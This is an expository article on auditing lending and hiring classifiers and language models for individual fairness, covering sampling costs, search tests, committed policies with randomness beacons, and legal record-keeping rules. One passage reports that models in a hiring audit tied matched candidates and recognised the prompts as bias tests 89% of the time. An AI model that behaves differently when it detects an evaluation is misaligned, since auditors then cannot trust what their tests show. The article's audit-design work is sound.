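At about ten seconds each, 2.4 million calls to GPT-6 Luna would take most of a year if run one at a time, or about seven hours if run 1,000 at a time. A regulator could easily have the resources for this, but a rejected applicant might not.

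These figures are for pairs at distance 0. If individual fairness allows a gap of 0.05 and the true gap is 0.1, the auditor has to detect an excess of 0.05, which takes roughly four times as many draws as detecting a gap of 0.1 at distance 0.

With repeated decisions, the auditor can also certify the pairs it tests, which it could not do with single decisions. With 1,200 draws per résumé, the auditor can put a margin of about 0.083 around all 1,000 observed gaps at once. If two résumés at distance 0 receive equal shares of yeses, their violation is then at most 0.083. A result that is not statistically significant does not by itself certify a pair, because the gap may be too small for the test to detect.

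### Pairs that nobody tested

The certificate covers only those 1,000 pairs. If none of the tested résumés mentioned a particular college, more draws on them would not reveal that the model rejects every applicant who mentions it.

If the auditor draws 1,000 pairs at random from a pool of applicants and establishes that none has a violation above the stated size, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of all the pairs in the pool have one. But 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs, so there could still be as many as 150,000 violations. The bound also doesn't apply to people outside the pool.

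### Searching for bad pairs

Since violations may be rare, auditors often search for them instead of testing random pairs. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, developed a search that uses gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the classifier's output. It starts with a real person's profile x₀ and the correct label y for that person. It then changes the profile in small steps, each time in the direction that most increases

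loss(f(x), y) − λd(x, x₀)²,

where f is the classifier, the loss measures how badly it predicts y, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original person. The search ends at someone similar to the original person for whom the classifier does worse.

The auditor divides the final loss by the original loss and averages this ratio over many people. If the average exceeds 1.25 by more than sampling error can explain, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the classifier is fair. Maity and colleagues adapted the 1.25 from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which compares selection rates between groups. On census data used to predict who earns over $50,000, the lower confidence limit for the ratio averaged 3.68 for an ordinary neural network and 1.02 for one trained to be individually fair. The limit averaged 5.71 for a method that equalizes results between groups, which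 suggests that this method made the treatment of individuals less fair.

With a large sample, the test's false-alarm rate is close to the intended rate, however long the search runs. The test can miss an unfair classifier if the search doesn't find examples that reveal the unfairness, so passing it doesn't prove that the classifier is fair.

The ratio also measures something different from the gap in probability. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.98 to 0.96 roughly doubles the loss, although the gap is only 0.02.

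The method requires correct labels and either the classifier's gradients or its parameters. Maity and colleagues consider it most suitable for internal investigators. It is also hard to apply to a résumé, because words can't be changed by small amounts.

Other search methods need only the classifier's decisions. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a tester takes two profiles that differ only in a sensitive feature, changes their other features at random, and uses a search algorithm to look for pairs with different outcomes. *GenFair* (2025) generates varied test cases for language models. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the responses to two prompts that mention different social groups, and counts a failure when the responses differ in meaning by more than a set threshold.

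If the model samples its answers, a single pair of answers is unreliable evidence in such a search. Suppose two answers from a fair model to the same résumé disagree 10% of the time. A search that tries 10,000 matched pairs once each would falsely report about 1,000 violations.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a remedy that needs only sampled outputs. The auditor collects k answers to each of two prompts and measures how far the two sets differ. The auditor then pools all 2k answers, divides them at random into two new sets of k and measures the difference again, repeating this many times. If few of the random divisions produce a difference as large as the original one, the prompts probably produce different answers. Rauba and colleagues compare free-text answers by their meaning, but for yes-or-no decisions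 the auditor can compare the numbers of yeses. The reshuffling requires no further calls to the model, although reaching the 0.005% level for 1,000 pairs takes at least 19,999 reshuffles per pair.

An auditor can make fewer calls by testing every pair with a few draws, then retesting only the most suspicious pairs with many. With 50 draws per résumé, 1,000 pairs take 100,000 calls. The auditor could then retest the 50 pairs with the largest observed gaps, using about 850 new draws per résumé, for a total of about 185,000 calls instead of 2.4 million. The retest must use new draws because the auditor chose these pairs for their extreme results in the first round. If nearly all the pairs are fair, a pair with a true gap of 0.4 will almost always be retested, but one with a true gap of 0.1 will be retested only about 17% of the time.

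### When another answer is a new draw

These calculations assume that each call uses fresh randomness. A provider that fixes the seed or stores its first answer could make a résumé with a 0.5 chance of passing look certain to pass or fail. If the model also writes an explanation and the wording is the same on every call, the auditor should suspect stored answers, a fixed seed or a temperature of 0.

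The auditor also needs the same model, prompt, settings and number of calls per applicant that the employer uses. If the employer takes a majority vote of seven answers, an answer with a probability of 0.6 on each call wins with a probability of 0.71, so an auditor who samples single answers would estimate the wrong policy.

Simplified prompts can mislead too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions against bias reduced disparities in simplified hiring prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models ranked side-by-side applications that differed only in the names. The models tied the candidates every time, and when asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. An auditor should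 therefore submit matched résumés separately, in the employer's usual format.

Providers may also update a model without changing its name. If the auditor submitted one résumé 392 times on Monday and its match on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like discrimination. Submitting the two résumés in random order would spread the effect of any update over both, and recording the time of every call would help the auditor detect one.

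## Disclosed probabilities and seeds that can be checked

An auditor who can read a classifier's probabilities can compare two applicants with one subtraction, instead of submitting each application hundreds of times. Some research on online learning, in which a program updates its policy as people arrive, gives the auditor this access. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) studies a program that decides on a small group of people in each round. The auditor sees the group and the current policy, and reports any one pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance d plus a tolerance α, or reports nothing if no pair does. The auditor doesn't have to write down d, only to recognise unfair treatment on seeing it. The program learns from these reports, and the share of rounds with a violation falls towards zero.

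Auditors may disagree, so Bechavod and Roth replaced the single auditor with a panel that reports a pair when a set share of its members object. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, allows any voting rule under which an extra objection can't cancel a report. For example, a panel of five might report a pair if the third member objects or if at least four members do. For any given pair, such a panel always decides as one particular member would, unless its rule is to report every gap or none. This is because, as the gap in probability grows, members start objecting in order of the distance they would assign to the pair, smallest first, and the panel starts reporting the pair when one particular member objects.

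### Why the auditor can't use draws instead

If this auditor subtracted outcomes instead of probabilities, a fair lender could fail every audit. In Bechavod and Roth's example, the lender tosses a coin to choose between a rule that approves only the first of two similar applicants and a rule that approves only the second. Each applicant has a 1/2 chance of approval, but an auditor who sees only the chosen rule finds a gap of 1 between them.

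Repeating the audit and averaging the verdicts doesn't help, because the auditor objects whichever way the coin lands. Someone has to average each applicant's decisions over the draws before the auditor compares the applicants.

Bechavod and Roth therefore have the learning program draw many rules from its policy in each round and show the auditor the averages. Their method needs as many draws per round as there are rounds. In Bechavod's version, the number of draws depends mainly on the tolerance α and grows roughly as 1/α².

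Suppose there are ten applicants and α is 0.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,800 draws put all ten averages within 0.025 of the true probabilities with 95% confidence. If the auditor then lowers the tolerance to 0.1, the audit will report every violation above 0.2, and every pair it reports will have a real violation above 0.05. The program can do this because it has the policy and can redraw without limit.

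### An experiment with decisions, scores and logits

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* measured how many fewer queries an auditor needs when they see more than a classifier's decisions. The experiment tested group fairness, specifically whether the classifier's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by more than 0.05. The classifiers were small neural networks that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The data came from a 2018 survey of Californians and from Adult, a standard benchmark.

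The auditor queried up to 4,000 test records in random order. After each answer, it compared how likely the answers so far were under two explanations, the best one with a gap above 0.05 and the best one with a gap of at most 0.05. It stopped and declared the classifier unfair if the answers were 16 times as likely under the first explanation, or stopped and cleared it if they were about five times as likely under the second.

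The auditor saw either only the decisions, the classifier's scores between 0 and 1, or its logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into scores. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs. All four classifiers exceeded the limit.

| Data and training | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 30 passes over the data | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
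| California, one pass | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, 30 passes | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, one pass | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 |

With decisions alone, the auditor correctly rejected the first classifier in 15 of the 20 runs and reached no verdict in the other five. With logits, it needed fewer than a third as many queries on average. But the audits with scores and logits tested a different quantity, the gap between the groups' average scores or logits, with its own tolerance. Some of the reduction in queries may come from that quantity being easier to test.

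The advantage disappeared in a second test, which compared men and women who actually earned over $50,000. On the Adult data, the true gaps were 0.075 and 0.082, not far above the limit, and most of the decision-only audits were inconclusive. Richer outputs did not consistently speed up the audits there. For the California classifiers, which met the limit, scores sped up the audits, but audits using logits were often inconclusive.

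Passing a group test is weak evidence about other comparisons. One classifier, trained to equalise the rates for men and women on the Adult data, reduced the overall gap to 0.004, but the rates still differed by 0.32 among people who earned over $50,000. An audit of individual fairness would need particular people's approval probabilities and some assurance that the classifier actually used the probabilities reported.

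### False reports that fit the decisions

Suppose the lender with the table of coin flips tells the auditor that every applicant has a 1/2 chance of approval. For 1,000 applicants, the table might contain 507 approvals, which is well within the usual variation of about 16 around 500. The reported probabilities look calibrated, as they do with Dawid's weather forecasters, even though here they are all false.

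The auditor can still catch some false reports by choosing a group in advance and comparing its number of approvals with the sum of its reported probabilities. If the reports are accurate, the two should be close. If the draws are also independent, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each person's reported probability.

The lender with two branches approved 1,240 of 2,000 applicants in the north and 960 of 2,000 very similar ones in the south. If it reported a probability of 0.55 for everyone, the expected total would match the actual 2,200 approvals. But the expected number at each branch would be 1,100, and both actual counts are about 6.3 standard deviations away from that.

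The lender could try to match the branches' decisions more closely by reporting probabilities of 0.575 in the north and 0.525 in the south, the largest difference that individual fairness allows. Each branch's results would still be about four standard deviations from the reported probability. Reporting 0.62 and 0.48 would fit the decisions, but the lender would be admitting a violation.

| What the lender does | What it reports | Whether single decisions can expose the report |
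|---|---|---|
| Follows a table of coin flips | 1/2 for everyone | No, if profiles don't repeat |
| Approves 62% in the north and 48% in the south | 0.55 for everyone | Yes, by comparing the branches |
| Always refuses ten particular people | 1/2 for everyone | Only if the auditor knows which ten to check |
| Always refuses one person | 0 for that person, then approves them by mistake | Yes, with one decision |

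A dishonest lender can therefore report any fair policy that matches its approval rates in the groups the auditor will check. If no fair policy matches those rates, the auditor could have shown that the lender's policy was unfair by comparing the rates, without the reports. So disclosure alone does little to catch a lender who is willing to lie. To make the reports useful, the auditor has to connect each decision to the probability behind it.

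### A draw that the lender can't choose

The lender and the auditor can make that connection with a public random number for each application:

1. Before anyone applies, the lender publishes a commitment to its policy.
2. Each application receives an identifier. At the end of the day, the lender publishes a commitment to the list of identifiers and profiles.
3. A public source then produces a random value that nobody could have predicted when the list closed.
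4. A fixed formula turns the random value and each identifier into a number u between 0 and 1. The lender approves the application if u is at most π(x).
5. The lender opens its commitments to the auditor, who recomputes the probabilities, the values of u and the decisions.

Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it is at most π(x) with probability π(x). The lender fixed the policy and the list before anyone knew u, so the committed probability was the applicant's actual chance.

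This exposes the lender that uses the table. If the lender commits to a policy of 1/2 for everyone but follows the table, its decisions will match the recomputed ones only about half the time. If it commits to the table, the auditor will see the zeros and ones. One decision per person is enough, because the auditor now knows each random draw as well as the decision.

The method resembles the hashed thresholds that Cotter and colleagues analysed, but those thresholds depended on the profile and on a hash function that the lender chose once. This method uses a new random value each day and a new identifier for each application, so two applicants with the same profile get separate draws, and someone who applies again gets a new draw.

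### Commitments and beacons

A commitment fixes a value now and keeps it hidden until its owner reveals it. It is usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. In *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science*, Stern, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) compare the string to a fingerprint, which is easy to check against a suspect but practically impossible to match to somebody else.

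If the hidden value has few possibilities, such as the 101 for a probability in whole per cent, anyone could find it by hashing them all. The owner therefore hashes the value together with a long random mask, and later reveals both. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) uses masks of at least 128 bits.

The lender has to commit to its policy before the random value is drawn. If it could set the policy after seeing that an applicant's u was 0.417, it could claim an approval probability of 0.41 to refuse the loan or 0.42 to approve it. Either probability might look fair beside those of similar applicants.

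A randomness beacon is a public service that issues fresh random values on a schedule. Nobody can predict a value before it is issued, and anyone can verify it afterwards. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand, which issues a value every three seconds. Several operators jointly produce each value, and no group of them smaller than a set threshold can predict or change it.

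The NoCherry protocol lets outsiders check that a sample from a private data set was drawn at random. The owner first commits to every item, and the beacon value then determines a number for each one. The owner must reveal every item whose number falls below a shared threshold. A lender would use the same calculation, but with a separate threshold, π(x), for each applicant.

People who don't want to rely on a beacon can make the random value together. In Silva and colleagues' scheme for choosing a judge, each party picks a number, and the remainder after dividing their sum by the number of candidates determines who is chosen. If at least one party picks at random and keeps the number secret, every candidate has the same chance, even if all the others collude. The parties commit to their numbers before revealing them because otherwise, as Stern and colleagues explain, someone who saw that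 the others' numbers added up to 3 could pick 2 to make the result 5. Silva and colleagues can also give candidates unequal chances by listing some of them more than once.

They designed the scheme with Brazil in mind. The Supreme Court there uses a computer program to assign cases at random and had refused requests to publish the program's details. A public draw isn't always fair either. Stern and colleagues recall that the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War publicly drew dates from a transparent urn. A later analysis found that dates late in the year, whose balls had gone into the urn last, tended to be drawn earlier.

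### The visa lottery

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) shows how such tools could improve the US diversity visa lottery, which awards a limited number of chances to immigrate. In 2011 the State Department cancelled that year's results because a programming error had led it to pick about 90% of the winners from the first two days of a month-long entry period.

Publishing the program would not have been enough to confirm that the right person won. Lottery software may take its random numbers from the state of the computer, such as the time of day. An LSE blog post about accountable algorithms points out that a reviewer can't recreate that state later.

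With a committed list of entries and a beacon, the department could compute u for every entry, select those with the lowest values, and publish the cutoff. Losing entrants could then compute their own u and check that it was above the cutoff, without seeing anyone else's application. In 2011, many losing entrants would have found through this check that they should have won.

A loan applicant could make a similar check, but the result would reveal something about the policy. A refused applicant with u = 0.05 would learn that their chance of approval had been below 5%. Lenders who want to keep their policies secret may object, as may applicants who would rather not know.

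### Several commitments, one of them shown

A lender could publish a hundred commitments to different policies, wait for the beacon, and open only the one whose decisions it liked best. Stern and colleagues describe a simple version of this, in which an official records two draws of a ball from an urn and broadcasts only the one with the preferred result.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much drawing extra samples helps an owner who wants to hide flaws in a data set. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, a random 10% sample misses all the bad ones with probability 0.35. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and show only the best one, the probability rises to 0.88.

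The proposed solution is to agree on a name for the commitment in advance, such as "loan policy, January 2027". Several independent servers register commitments, and each accepts only one per name. The auditor demands a receipt from every server, so one honest server is enough to prevent a second valid commitment under that name.

The owner could still see a bad draw, claim that a server didn't respond and start again under a new name. The auditor therefore checks the servers' records directly. If a commitment exists under the agreed name and the owner can't produce a complete set of receipts for it, the audit fails. This rule is strict because it applies even when a genuine server fault caused the missing receipts.

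The servers must also use the same beacon value even if the commitment reaches them at slightly different times. In NoCherry, the commitment includes the current beacon round, and every server uses the value from two rounds later or rejects the commitment as late. In 630 trials with three servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the prescribed round. These trials ran on a local test system, so they don't measure how often delays on a real network would cause rejections.

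The calculations take little computing time. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds, and checking a receipt, including checking which items the beacon had selected, took less than 0.25 seconds.

### Proofs that keep the policy secret

The auditor in the five steps can read the policy and the profiles. The lender could keep them secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the lender could prove that the committed policy gives the committed profile a probability below u, so refusing the loan was correct. The verifier would not learn the policy's formula or the exact probability.

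*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* outlines a protocol that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to build decision logs whose integrity the public can verify. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar tools to government access to encrypted data, where the rules for granting access may be secret. The records this produces show whether officials followed the rules, and nobody can backdate an entry.

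A proof that the lender followed its policy doesn't show that the policy is fair, because a lender can commit to a table of zeros and ones that gives similar applicants opposite decisions, and follow it perfectly. To show fairness, the lender would also have to prove that no two committed profiles have probabilities further apart than the metric allows. With many applicants, that could mean millions of pairs, and Karamuk and colleagues note that zero-knowledge methods require far more computation than their own checks.

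Sometimes the lender can prove that a policy is fair without checking every pair of applicants. Suppose the policy uses only a credit score from 300 to 850, and the distance between two applicants is again the difference in score divided by 100, capped at 1. There are 151,525 pairs of different scores, but the lender only has to prove that each of the 550 one-point steps changes the probability by at most 0.01. The change between any two scores is the sum of the changes over the steps between them, so it must also be within its limit.

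### What a perfect match leaves open

The shortcut checks every possible score, so it also covers people who never applied. A commitment to the whole program lets the auditor analyse the formula for them, whereas a commitment to a list of applicants' probabilities would cover only the people on the list.

For example, a logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is a quarter of the weight on the score. With a weight of 0.04 per point, the probability never changes by more than 0.01 per point, so no two people can form a violation, whether or not they apply. This is easy to prove for a formula with one input but may be infeasible for a large neural network with many inputs, in which case the auditor could check only the profiles they can test.

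| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the policy before applications arrive | The lender didn't adapt the policy to the people who applied | Whether the policy is fair |
| Beacon value published after the list closes | The lender didn't choose the draws | Whether the list is complete |
| Recomputed decisions | The lender followed the policy for the recorded profiles | Whether the profiles are true |
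| Comparison of committed probabilities | None of the pairs compared has a violation | Whether the metric is right, and how the policy treats other pairs |

The easiest way for a lender to evade the scheme is to record false profiles. Under the sloping policy, an applicant with a score of 690 has a 0.9 chance of approval. If the lender records the score as 610, the chance falls to 0.1, and every later calculation will confirm the result. The lender could give each applicant the profile in the commitment and the mask needed to check it. Applicants could then correct a wrong income or score, but they would find it much harder to dispute a loan officer's rating of their "reliability".

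A lender could also leave an application off the list. An applicant who had a signed receipt with their identifier would notice the omission, but an auditor who saw only the list would not. Karamuk and colleagues make the same point about their samples, which show the quality of the committed items but not whether the owner committed to everything.

If privacy rules prevent the auditor from opening every profile, the auditor can open a random sample instead. Suppose each profile is opened with probability 0.1. If the lender altered 50 decisions, the chance of finding at least one is above 99%, but if it altered only one, the chance of finding it is 10%. A sample can therefore show that a lender generally follows its policy, but it does little to protect one person whom the lender wants to refuse.

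Cryptography can't supply the metric. A lender can prove that it satisfies a published metric d even if d treats two postcodes as very different for no good reason. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) makes a related objection to Kroll and colleagues' proposals. It argues that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code, so randomization or constraints fixed in advance can't guarantee that bias is absent. If some people have low credit scores because earlier lenders treated them unfairly, a policy that treats equal scores equally can pass that unfairness on.

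### What records the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The employer must have an independent auditor audit the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary. Under the city's rules, the summary gives selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the ratio of each rate to that of the most often selected group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median.

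All these figures are group averages, so they wouldn't show whether an employer selected candidates with a table of coin flips. The law doesn't require the employer to publish any candidate's probability or the seed behind a decision, and it doesn't set a minimum ratio for tools.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, so that providers and users can trace how the systems worked and identify risks. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

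The Act specifies what the logs of remote biometric identification systems must contain, but it has no such list for lending or hiring. A lender's log could record the time, the profile and the decision but omit the approval probability π(x) and the random number. Authorities can demand technical documentation and, under stricter conditions, source code. They could often compute π(x) from the code and the logged profiles, but they couldn't confirm that a particular decision came from that probability without the random number.

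A person affected by such a system can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act doesn't say that the explanation must include the person's probability, and it doesn't give applicants access to anyone else's, which they would need for a comparison. Lenders could log this information using little extra storage, since Karamuk and colleagues' commitments take about 67 bytes per item.
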